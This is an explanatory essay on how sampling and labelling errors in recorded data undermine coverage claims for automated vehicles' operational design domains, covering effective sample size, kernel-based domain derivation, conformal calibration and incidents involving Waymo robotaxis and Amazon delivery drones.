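# Specification uncertainty in operational design domains: how sampling error in labelled data affects coverage claims

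## Operational design domains and the data used to define them

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work safely. These can include weather, light, road type, speed, traffic and location. For a low-speed shuttle, the ODD might consist of fixed urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists. For a system that drives itself on motorways, it might include only dry, four-lane divided roads. Both examples come from *OpenODD*, a concept paper for a machine-readable ODD format published by ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes.

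The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from driving automation. SAE International, an engineering society, defines it in J3016, the standard that sorts automated driving into levels. The definition covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A vehicle at level 3 or 4 drives itself only within its ODD, while a level 5 vehicle has an ODD without limits. Aviation and rail have since adopted the idea. Safety arguments rely heavily on the ODD because a developer who claims to have tested a system across its domain needs a domain to measure against. Developers increasingly define that domain from recorded data.

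### The design domain and the target domain

An ODD describes a system, and the target operational domain (TOD) describes where that system will be used. ISO 34503 (2023) defines the TOD as the conditions in which the system is expected to operate. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines it more broadly, as the real-world conditions the system may experience during deployment. Only the BSI definition covers a freak snowfall in May, which nobody expects but the vehicle may still experience. The broader definition is more useful for questions about missing data, so TOD here means the conditions the system will actually meet.

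The ODD can lie inside the TOD. For example, a motorway system designed for dry roads but sold to year-round commuters will meet rain, which its designers excluded. ISO calls for risk mitigation in this case, and more generally for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD. The two domains can also overlap in part. A shuttle designed for daylight use on city streets and country lanes might run only in a city centre, until midnight. It would never use the country lanes, and it was not designed for driving after dark. The ODD can also be wider than the TOD. If a vehicle designed for rain and snow operates in a desert town, even excellent snow tests add nothing to the safety argument for that town.

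ISO states that the TOD is often a superset of the ODD, but a few lines later states that the ODD of any system operating within a TOD is, in general, a superset of that TOD. These statements are consistent if the first describes what usually happens and the second describes what a city or regulator should require. ISO also calls the TOD a requirement for ODDs to meet, but acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover every occurrence in a TOD.

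### Parameters, ranges and relations

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a small example of an ODD in which the system may operate on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. The example uses three parameters: road type (motorway, regional or rural), presence of a pedestrian (true or false) and speed (a real number). The operational domain is the product of the three sets of values, so it contains every possible combination. The ODD sets one condition on each parameter and is the subset of the operational domain in which all three conditions hold.

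Shakeri distinguishes the ODD from the ODD specification, the finite list of statements that somebody writes to describe it. This distinction allows for the description to be wrong. Even in this simple example, the English sentence includes a speed of exactly 60 km/h, but Shakeri's formula excludes it because it reads "less than 60".

A written ODD consists of a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes the relations between them. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) place a car's speed and an aircraft's altitude in the taxonomy. The ontology describes how a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed and how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. ISO 34503 groups the parameters into scenery (junctions, lanes, road surface),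 environmental conditions (rainfall, illumination, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Shakeri objects to the common phrase "ODD taxonomy" for such a list, because the list describes the operational domain in general and an ODD is one system's region within it.

Without an ontology, a taxonomy's ranges allow nonsensical combinations of conditions. For example, a taxonomy with temperatures from −20 to 40 °C and snowfall from none to heavy includes heavy snow at 35 °C. Anyone who computes coverage by counting combinations then has to decide whether to include that one in the total.

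ASAM separates two senses in which an ODD can be complete. A description is complete if it places every attribute of the underlying ontology inside or outside the boundary, which a program could check. The ontology itself can never be exhaustive, so a description can pass this check and still omit glare if nobody thought of low sun as a parameter.

### Written beforehand or derived afterwards

Traditionally, experts write the ODD early in development, using experience and standards. According to Christensen and colleagues, this works well where people understand the environment and the system's behaviour. The difficulty is mostly in the ontology. The range of a single parameter may be obvious, but the relationships between parameters can depend on processes, such as weather, that nobody can specify in advance.

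Experts also overlook relevant conditions, even in a comparatively simple environment such as the motorway. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) give the examples of extreme weather and of cyclists or pedestrians who are not allowed there. They also argue that a finite specification has to divide conditions into relevant and irrelevant, and that every such division is wrong somewhere because anything physically possible can happen.

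The alternative is to collect data first and derive the ODD from them. Christensen and colleagues do this with kernels, which are smooth functions centred on the recorded points. Developers have good reason to want such a method because data reflect real operating conditions and can contain dependencies that no expert could state, and new recordings can update the result. For an older system without a usable description, this may be the only practical way to start.

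A drawback of deriving an ODD from data is that the ODD covers the conditions where data are dense, and density is not evidence of safety. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the recordings stay inside the ODD, while valid conditions that nobody recorded are left out. They have not evaluated the method with mislabelled samples or with conditions that shift between development and operation, both of which are quite common for a company with one prototype and a team of annotators.

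### Three kinds of label

Such data consists of scenes. A scene is a snapshot with one value for each ODD parameter and the sensor data from that moment. Calling a scene "labelled" can mean three different things.

- A condition tag records the circumstances, such as rain, urban road and night.
- An inside/outside tag records whether the scene belongs to the ODD.
- A task label records the correct answer for the system's own job, for instance that a pedestrian is standing at a given spot in the image.

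A wrong condition tag distorts coverage by putting a scene into the wrong combination of conditions, while a wrong task label distorts the measured performance. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that manual labelling can have a high error rate and that the errors can disproportionately affect particular classes of input.

The inside/outside tag differs from the other tags because it requires a judgement about the ODD itself. If the ODD is already written, an annotator can compare the scene with its rules. But if the ODD is to be derived from the data, there are no rules yet, so the annotator is in effect deciding the ODD one scene at a time.

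### Specification uncertainty and the two insufficiencies

Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether the written or derived ODD matches the conditions it is meant to describe. This doubt depends on the available evidence, so an ODD can be exactly right and still be uncertain if its owner has no evidence that it is right.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides the standard vocabulary for this defect. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, when every component works as built but the car still behaves dangerously, for example because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. ISO singles out machine learning as an area where such causes matter. It traces these hazards to insufficiencies of specification and to performance insufficiencies.

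Burton and Herd use a formula to distinguish performance insufficiencies from specification insufficiencies. For every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A* about the ODD and the rest of the system, the output of the model *M* must satisfy the guarantees *G*. Performance insufficiencies are shortcomings in *M*. The model may fail on a scene unlike its training data, or give different outputs for two nearly identical scenes. Specification insufficiencies are shortcomings in *A* and *G*. The assumptions may leave out part of the input space, the safety requirements may miss a hazard, or an assumption that was true at design time may become false.

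If a detector misses a pedestrian in fog, its performance is insufficient when the ODD includes fog, but the specification is insufficient when nobody considered fog and the town has forty foggy mornings a year. It is harder to tell these defects apart when the ODD is derived from data, because one gap in the recordings can produce both if the same scenes train the detector and define the domain. Burton and Herd therefore treat the dataset as an implicit specification. Their safety argument has one claim for the selection of observations and a separate claim for the accuracy of the labels.

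### From the world to the claim

In this invented example, a company has one prototype delivery vehicle. Between April and September, the vehicle makes 30 recorded drives in one town, and the company labels 100 scenes from each drive, 3,000 in all. The scenes contain 180 distinct condition combinations, 45 of which occur exactly once. The company wants to derive an ODD from the scenes, test the vehicle against it and state in its safety case how much of the domain the tests cover. Several steps lie between real driving conditions and that statement, and each can introduce a different error.

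| Link | Error that can enter | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| World to prototype | Sampling bias | One vehicle, one town and no winter |
| Prototype to recordings | Sampling error | Another 30 drives in the same months would have met other rare combinations |
| Recordings to labels | Labelling error | An annotator tags drizzle as dry |
| Labels to ODD | Boundary error | The derived ODD leaves out wet cobbles at night, or admits fog that nobody has checked |
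| ODD to tests | Test selection error | Dry daytime scenes fill most of the test set |
| Tests to coverage claim | Inference error | The company divides by the wrong total, or counts a tested combination as a safe one |

Careful work in later steps does not correct an error made in an earlier one. The test team could run every combination in the derived ODD without testing any January conditions. More drives in the same town and the same months would reduce the sampling error but not the sampling bias. Scenes from one drive also resemble each other, so the 3,000 scenes carry less information than 3,000 independent ones would.

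### What "95% of the domain" can mean

If the company writes that its tests cover 95% of the domain, "the domain" could mean either the ODD or the TOD. The difference matters because tests can cover all of a narrow ODD but little of the town. The percentage can also be read in three ways.

Coverage can be measured as a share of listed combinations. Suppose the taxonomy and ontology together allow 189 combinations, and the company replays all its recorded scenes as tests. If those scenes include 180 of the combinations, coverage is 95%. This figure depends on how finely the list divides conditions. Adding one parameter for the road surface, bare or leaf-covered, doubles the list to 378. If the vehicle met only bare roads between April and September, coverage falls to 48% without any change in the recordings.

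Coverage can be measured as a share of operating time, with each covered combination weighted by its probability in the TOD. The nine missing combinations might account for a hundredth of the year's deliveries or a third of them, and we cannot tell which from the list alone. ASAM's inventory of user needs accordingly lists exposure to a scenario separately from coverage, for use in weighting test results.

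Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the weights can matter, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers both cover every item on the list, but one tests 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while the other tests 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, roughly three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7%.

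The 95% can instead be the share of conditions in which the vehicle's performance was shown, which is probably what most readers of a safety case take it to mean. A single success is very weak evidence of performance, because a system that fails half the time passes one test half the time. A modest standard would be 95% confidence that the vehicle handles a given combination in at least nine scenes out of ten. Meeting it requires 29 independent scenes without a failure, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. The 45 combinations with one scene each cannot meet it. The other 135 share 2,955 scenes and have at least two each, so at most 99 of them can have 29 or more. Even if the vehicle never fails, the company has shown performance to this standard in at most 99 of the 189 listed combinations, or 52%. The true figure is lower because scenes from the same drive resemble each other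 and so are not fully independent.

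## Why one prototype can misrepresent the real domain

Driving more can strengthen the delivery company's case if the problem with its recordings is sampling error, the chance difference between the recorded scenes and the driving they came from. More driving does not reduce sampling bias, which comes from how the company collects its scenes.

Suppose it rains during 10% of the town's driving over a full year, but during only 6% between April and September. A sample of 3,000 independent scenes from those months would give an estimate of about 6%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Another 9,000 scenes from the same months would halve the standard error, but the estimate would still be about four points below the full-year figure the company needs. The narrower confidence interval would make the wrong estimate look more trustworthy.

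Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) draw the same distinction for neural networks in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Developers only see a sample of the target population, so any estimate of how a network will perform in the field is uncertain. Problems in the sampling can also make the estimate systematically wrong, which Abrecht and colleagues consider worse.

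### How a single vehicle biases the record

Biases of place and season are the easiest to see. Data recorded during one summer in a town without trams will contain no snow and no trams. Even a full year of recordings goes out of date. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

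Operators also avoid some conditions. When a safety driver sensibly postpones a run because of a storm, the storm never enters the data. This bias is worse than a random gap because people tend to avoid the conditions hardest for the vehicle.

Other conditions occur during a drive but don't appear in the recorded data. If the prototype's cameras cannot pick up a film of diesel on the road, an annotator will tag the scene as an ordinary dry road. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that there is a more basic mismatch, because people describe a domain by its road layouts, weather and road users, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers. They show a piece of street art that an object detector classified as a bus, and few people writing an ODD would think to list street art. They propose probing the trained network to find out where it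 actually works, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

The prototype's driving changes what other people do. A cautious vehicle that leaves long gaps will record many drivers cutting in, and a more assertive production version would meet different behaviour on the same streets. It can be hard to tell whether the vehicle caused the behaviour it recorded. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and four cars passed the bus while the robotaxi waited. The robotaxi sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals, received the wrong answer and drove on. The car behind it passed the bus too. That driver may have gone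 because the robotaxi did, or may have gone anyway, and a recording of the scene cannot show which.

Finally, every prototype has quirks in how it was built, such as the exact angle of a camera. Abrecht and colleagues note that sensor data differ between camera types and change as a sensor ages. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) reviews a proposal in which the vehicle monitors its own condition and narrows its permitted domain when a component degrades. If the usable domain depends on the vehicle's condition, recordings from one carefully maintained prototype will describe a wider domain than a worn delivery van can operate in.

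### Why 3,000 scenes can be worth 144

Scenes from one drive resemble each other because they share a route, an hour and usually the weather. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent scenes that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of scenes, *m* is the number of scenes per drive and *r* is the correlation between two scenes from the same drive. If *r* is 0, all 3,000 scenes count. If *r* is 1, the scenes in each drive are copies of one another, so only 30 count. With *r* = 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 3,000 scenes count as about 144.

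This loss matters a great deal for conditions that never turned up. If a condition makes up a share *p* of driving, *n* independent scenes will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%. For 3,000 independent scenes the limit is about 0.1%, and for 144 it is about 2%. A condition that the company had dismissed as rarer than one scene in a thousand could in fact occur in one scene in fifty. (The effective sample size is exact only for the variance of an average, so its use here is an approximation.)

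The table shows what the company would gain from different ways of recording, with *r* held at 0.2.

| Drives | Scenes per drive | Labelled scenes | Effective scenes | 95% upper limit for an unseen condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 278 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,071 | 0.3% |

Labelling ten times as many scenes from the same drives adds almost no information, because 30 drives are equivalent to at most 30/0.2 = 150 independent scenes. Spreading the same labelling budget over more drives helps a lot. But all of these limits apply only to summer driving in one town, and they cannot be used to estimate how often it snows there in January.

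The value of *r* also differs between conditions. Fog may last for a whole drive, which puts *r* close to 1. With 30 drives, the upper limit for fog is then almost 10%, even within the recorded months. Cyclists come and go within seconds, so their *r* may be close to 0. Using a single value for the whole dataset is convenient, but the company should estimate *r* separately for the conditions that matter most.

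Dependence also affects the test results. Abrecht and colleagues warn that nearly identical images from one sequence can end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the measured performance unreliable. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, avoids this problem because each city is assigned to only one set. The delivery company could do the same with whole drives. Its standard of 29 independent scenes without a failure also becomes harder to meet. If it counts only one scene per drive as independent, a combination of conditions has to occur in at least 29 of the 30 drives to qualify.

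### What one unit cannot reveal about the others

Suppose the company wants to know how often its vehicles will fail to detect a pedestrian. It has measured this on the prototype, but it will sell a fleet. The variance of the measured average, as an estimate for the whole fleet, has two parts:

variance = (between-unit variance)/P + (within-unit variance)/n

*P* is the number of prototypes and *n* is the total number of independent scenes from all of them. Suppose a single prototype misses 10% of pedestrians, and the true miss rates of individual vehicles have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points because of small differences in mounting and calibration. With 144 effective scenes, the within-unit part of the standard error is 2.5 points, and combining it with the 2-point variation between vehicles gives 3.2 points. As the prototype collects more scenes, the within-unit part approaches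 zero and the standard error approaches 2 points. With five prototypes, it would approach 0.9 points.

The company also does not know that the figure is 2 points, because estimating the variance between units requires at least two of them. One prototype provides only one average, so calculating a confidence interval from its scenes amounts to setting the between-unit variance to zero. The company could use a figure from manufacturing tolerances or an earlier model, but it would then have to argue that the figure applies to the current one. Recording with several prototypes would let the company estimate the variance directly.

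One prototype's peculiarities are chance differences across the fleet, since another prototype would have had others, but they behave exactly like a bias for a company that owns only that prototype. The same formula applies to towns and years, and the company has only one of each. Driving more prototypes of the same design in the same town would not change the town and year terms.

### Conditions that deployed systems met

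Waymo's recent recalls are well-documented examples, because US manufacturers must file a report with the road safety regulator, NHTSA, when they recall a vehicle. Waymo has far more than one prototype, so these cases show which problems remain even with a great deal of data.

The clearest specification fault came to light in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). Waymo's vehicles treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, sometimes after asking a remote assistant for confirmation. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, Waymo reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. The specification covered individual dark signals but apparently not the simultaneous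 failure of so many. Testing a single prototype could not have revealed this, because one vehicle cannot make enough requests to create a backlog. Waymo responded with an update that lets the vehicles cross such junctions more decisively (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers all 3,791 vehicles with the affected system. The robotaxi detected the water but responded wrongly, which is a performance fault. Waymo first addressed it by changing the specification. On the day of the incident, it narrowed the approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from faster roads at risk of flooding. The old specification had included a condition that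 the vehicles could not handle. The new one is safer, but it also stops the fleet from collecting data about floods.

Waymo's handling of motorway roadworks was another fault of performance. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Waymo's vehicles had carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year before the public launch, and testing had covered millions of miles on real and simulated roads. Even so, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which robotaxis entered construction zones. In Phoenix they drove past ramp closure signs, and in the San Francisco Bay Area they drove between cones. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The 13 events fell on only three dates, so they too count as fewer than 13 independent observations.

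All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had new software by the end of June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that they entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and another three times within days of a further update. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving across the country. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy when it filed a new recall in November. No one had reported a collision or an injury from these events. Crews can close a lane in many ways, and the repeated failures suggest that neither the original mileage nor the first remedy covered enough of them.

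A second recall that month followed a collision in which a robotaxi was obeying a police officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. This also looks like a performance fault under a combination of two individually ordinary conditions.

Illegal passing of school buses had a different cause, which Waymo traces in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to a software release of 20 August 2025. The release changed how the system predicts other road users' behaviour. When a vehicle had stopped correctly for a bus, the system then classified the vehicle as being in the bus's way and drove on. The buses were inside the domain, so this was again a performance fault. Even so, a sample of vehicle behaviour from July no longer described the fleet by late September, although nothing on the road had changed. Waymo updated every vehicle in November 2025, but Claims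 Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after that remedy.

### Whether a narrow domain makes one prototype enough

A company with one vehicle might reply that these systems attempted too much, and that a fenced area in daylight is simple enough for one prototype to record. This is partly right. Marko and colleagues accept that developers can identify the typical conditions of a comparatively simple environment with high confidence, and they note that automated shuttles already in service mostly keep to fixed routes or low speeds.

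However, one prototype is enough only if its drives include every relevant condition that occurs inside the fence, which may take a year or longer. The area also has to stay as it was during recording, or the operator has to learn of changes before the vehicles encounter them. The vehicles need a way to detect excluded conditions that occur anyway. The deployed vehicles also have to match the prototype and be few enough not to get in each other's way.

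Restricting the weather and hours of operation does little to address most of these problems. The Austin robotaxi passed the school bus in clear weather and daylight, on a dry road with a 35 mph limit, and a cautious ODD would probably have allowed all of those conditions.

Amazon's delivery drones in Tolleson, Arizona, are a harder test because their domain was narrow. They flew only within seven miles of one warehouse, according to DroneXL (2025). On 1 October 2025 a mobile crane arrived at a building site in that area, and its crew had raised it by 8:00, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The first drone hit the crane at about 9:49, according to the NTSB (2025), and a second hit it at about 9:58, according to the NTSB's separate record. By then the crane operator had stopped work to look into the first impact.

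AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon is confident neither the drones nor their supporting technology had a fault. The company blamed its procedures and promised to check for moving obstructions in future. This explanation, which Amazon has an interest in because it clears its aircraft, puts the fault in the specification, which treated the skyline as fixed. DroneXL points instead to the drones' obstacle detection, which would make it a fault of performance. Both explanations could be right, since a drone that reliably avoided cranes would not have needed to know about this one.

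Flights before 1 October, however many, could not have recorded that crane. They might have recorded other cranes, and so prompted Amazon to list temporary structures as a condition and look for them every morning. A prototype for a small area has to record less variety in roads and weather, but the operator still needs to find out what has changed there since the recordings ended.

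## Drawing the boundary of the domain from labelled examples

The delivery company has to use its labelled scenes to draw the boundary of the domain. The boundary can be wrong in two ways. A false exclusion leaves out a valid condition, meaning one that belongs in the domain and that the vehicle can handle. A false inclusion lets in a condition that is unsafe or that nobody has checked. With false exclusions, the company loses deliveries because the van stops or hands over to a person in conditions it could have managed, such as a wet evening. False inclusions can hurt people. They also weaken the coverage claim, because the domain then contains conditions for which no test scene exists.

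Some conditions cause an error wherever the company draws the boundary. Suppose the van could handle wet cobbles at night but never encountered them while recording. Leaving them out of the domain is a false exclusion, but including them also counts as a false inclusion because nobody has checked that the van can handle them. The company can resolve this only by testing the van on wet cobbles at night.

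Measuring the rates of these errors requires already knowing the correct boundary. Researchers therefore test their methods on invented shapes or on systems with a published domain, and count anything a method includes from outside the known domain as an error.

### Why boxes and hulls enclose empty space

We can plot the van's recorded scenes with rainfall on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 10 mm per hour, and speed on the vertical axis, from 0 to 50 km/h. The van drives at any speed in up to 2 mm of rain per hour, but never above 20 km/h in heavier rain. The scenes therefore fill an L shape, with a tall arm on the left and a low arm along the bottom.

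The simplest boundary takes the range of each parameter separately. Rain runs from 0 to 10 and speed from 0 to 50 km/h, so the derived ODD is the whole rectangle. The L fills only 52% of it. The rectangle includes 50 km/h in a downpour because both values occur in the recordings, although never together.

A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains every point, like a rubber band stretched around pins. It cuts off the top right corner of the rectangle, but its edge runs straight from the top of the L's tall arm to the end of the low one. The space between that edge and the L contains no scenes, yet it makes up 32% of the hull and includes a speed of 35 km/h in 5 mm of rain. More scenes of the same kind would not remove this gap, because the van's driving produces the L and a convex hull cannot bend inward to follow it.

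### How the kernel method works

Christensen and colleagues avoid this by building the region outwards from the recorded points. They first reserve some of the inside scenes for calibration and merge near-identical records among the rest. Without merging, a van waiting at a red light for a minute would look like strong support for one condition. In a test with many duplicates, merging raised the derived region's overlap with the duplicate-free region from 0.685 to 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement.

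Each remaining scene becomes an anchor point with its own kernel, a smooth bump that is highest at the anchor. The height of the bump at a condition *x* is the local affinity:

a_i(x) = exp(−½ Σ_k (x_k − x_ik)² / w_ik²)

Here *x_k* is the value of parameter *k* at the condition, *x_ik* is its value at anchor *i*, and *w_ik* is the width of that anchor's kernel along the parameter. The affinity is 1 at the anchor, 0.61 one width away and 0.14 two widths away. The local affinities then combine into a single number between 0 and 1:

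a(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − a_i(x))

A condition one width from each of two anchors gets a value of 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. A condition two widths from each of twenty anchors gets about 0.95, so many fairly distant anchors can count for more than two close ones.

The method also sets the widths from the data. It finds the distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour and takes the median as the typical gap. The largest permitted width is the typical gap times the square root of ln *N*, where *N* is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors that is about 2.6 gaps, enough to bridge the space between neighbours. The width shrinks exponentially as an anchor's nearest neighbour gets further away. Along a single parameter, an anchor five typical gaps from its neighbour gets a width of only about a fifth of a gap. One foggy scene far from the others therefore adds only a small, isolated region to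 the ODD and does not make it include fog in general.

If the company also has scenes labelled as outside the ODD, the method uses them to trim the region. It finds the outside scene with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it by a fixed factor, and repeats until every outside scene has an affinity below a chosen limit, such as 0.01. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes. In 72 trial settings on invented shapes, trimming removed at most 5% of the valid test points that had been inside the region. The limit holds only at the labelled outside scenes, so an unsafe area with no labelled examples can stay in the region.

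Finally, the method applies a membership threshold, and a condition belongs to the derived ODD if its affinity reaches that threshold.

The method requires parameters for which the distance between two values reflects how different the conditions are. In the aircraft tests, it treated the code number of the previous advisory as a position on a scale, and it treated headings of −180° and +180° as far apart although they are the same direction. If a company coded urban, rural and motorway roads as 1, 2 and 3, the method would treat rural roads as halfway between urban roads and motorways.

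### What the tests found

Christensen and colleagues compared the kernels with a convex hull on several invented shapes, using 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5. They measured overlap as the area shared by the derived and true regions divided by the area of their union. They also removed a block of states from real aircraft collision-avoidance data and measured how often each method classified points from that block as inside the domain.

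| Test | Measure | Convex hull | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.488 | 0.855 |
| Banana shape | Overlap | 0.338 | 0.775 |
| Ring with a hole | Overlap | 0.898 | 0.892 |
| Block removed from aircraft data | False-inclusion rate (lower is better) | 0.547 | 0.042 |
| Same block, with outside points supplied | False-inclusion rate | – | 0.0055 |

The hull scores slightly better than the kernels on the ring, even though it fills in the hole completely. The hole has only a fifteenth of the ring's area, so including it hardly changes the overlap. The kernels' errors mostly form a thin border around the true region. If the hole were the one dangerous combination of speed and rain, the hull would be the wrong method despite its higher overlap score.

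The block removed from the aircraft data contained states with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to the closest approach. The hull included more than half of the test points in the block because recorded states surrounded it. The kernels included about one in 24 (0.042), and one in 180 once the researchers supplied the block's own points as outside examples. The lower rate is encouraging, but it applies to a region that somebody already knew to exclude. The rate of 0.042 is a better guide to dangers that nobody has labelled, but only if the recordings contain no states from the dangerous region.

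The kernels did much worse on false exclusion. The aircraft data come from two versions of a future collision-avoidance system: a vertical version, which advises pilots to climb or descend, and a horizontal version, which advises them to turn. Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then checked each derived ODD at a million points. They drew half of these points evenly from a slightly enlarged parameter range and made the other half by slightly altering recorded states. At thresholds calibrated to exclude 10% of valid states, recall, the share of valid points that the ODD included, was 0.592 for the vertical version and 0.461 for the horizontal one. Precision, the share of included points that were valid, stayed above 0.99.

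Most of the loss occurs because the recordings do not cover large parts of the known domain. Even with the threshold set almost to zero, recall rose only to 0.633 and 0.655. More data did not help, since two random subsets of 5,000 anchors for the vertical system achieved recalls of 0.633 and 0.634, about the same as the full set with 124 times as many. The known domain in both cases is also a box of parameter ranges, so the crude method of taking each parameter's range separately would recover it almost perfectly if the recordings reached the ends of every range. Neither approach is better in general, because the right choice depends on whether the empty regions are dangerous or simply unvisited, which cannot be determined from the points alone.

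The kernel method also performed poorly on an invented domain in five dimensions. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the points outside the domain, and its overlap with the true region was at most 0.029 under the standard width rule. With more parameters, each condition has many more anchors at moderate distances, and their small affinities add up. Narrower kernels raised the overlap to as much as 0.645, but Christensen and colleagues have not found a principled rule for choosing the width. Most road ODDs have more than five parameters, so a company should not expect the two-dimensional results to apply. Calibrating the threshold helps considerably, and in a separate trial on three shapes, including this one, it excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

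### Split-conformal calibration

Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using split-conformal calibration, a general statistical method for turning a score into a decision with a known error rate. The company first chooses a false-exclusion budget ε, say 10%. It then computes the affinity of each of the *n* reserved calibration scenes and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest affinity, where *k* is ε(*n* + 1) rounded down. For 100 scenes and a 10% budget, *k* is 10.

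The guarantee holds if the next valid scene is drawn in the same way as the calibration scenes. Its affinity is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. Ten of those places are below the tenth-lowest calibration scene, so the chance of wrongly excluding the new scene is 10/101, or 9.9%. This works for any score and any distribution of conditions, which explains much of the method's appeal. In trials with between 250 and 2,500 calibration scenes, Christensen and colleagues aimed to wrongly exclude 10% of valid scenes and observed average rates between 9.85% and 10.35%.

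The 9.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but it has only one. The realised exclusion rate varies from set to set, following a Beta(10, 91) distribution with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) worked through the equivalent case for prediction intervals in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. By their figures, about 46% of such calibrations would miss the 10% target, and about 10% would exclude more than 14%.

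They propose a stricter rule that limits the chance of missing the target. If the company wants to be 95% confident of excluding no more than 10% of valid scenes, it should use the fifth-lowest of its 100 affinities instead of the tenth. Average exclusion then falls to about 5%, but the lower threshold also enlarges the region and lets in more invalid scenes. Using more calibration scenes would be better. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 for most purposes. For a set of that size, the variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exclusion rate a standard deviation of just under one percentage point.

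These calculations assume that future scenes resemble the calibration scenes, which is a strong assumption for a company with 30 summer drives. Christensen and colleagues select calibration scenes at random from the whole pool. If the company did the same, nearly every calibration scene would have close neighbours among the anchors from the same drive. The resulting high affinities would make the threshold too high, and the van would reject far more than 10% of valid scenes on a new drive. Withholding whole drives avoids this problem but leaves little data. A 10% budget needs at least nine calibration scenes, so nine withheld drives with one scene each would just be enough. The realised exclusion rate would still average 10%, but with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

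Calibration also doesn't limit false inclusion. If the company replaced the affinity with a random number, the guarantee would still hold and the van would reject about 10% of valid scenes, but it would also reject only about 10% of unsafe ones. The aircraft results show that the false-exclusion guarantee is limited too. It applies only when states turn up as often as they did in the recordings, and many of the test points lay in regions the recordings didn't cover. As a result, 41% and 54% of valid test points were lost despite the 10% limit.

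When annotators wrongly label outside scenes as inside, the false-exclusion rate can look better even though the boundary is worse. Suppose five of the 100 calibration scenes are outside scenes and have the five lowest affinities. The threshold, set at the tenth-lowest affinity, then falls at the fifth-lowest valid scene. The van excludes about 5% of valid scenes instead of 10%, but the lower threshold also admits more unsafe scenes.

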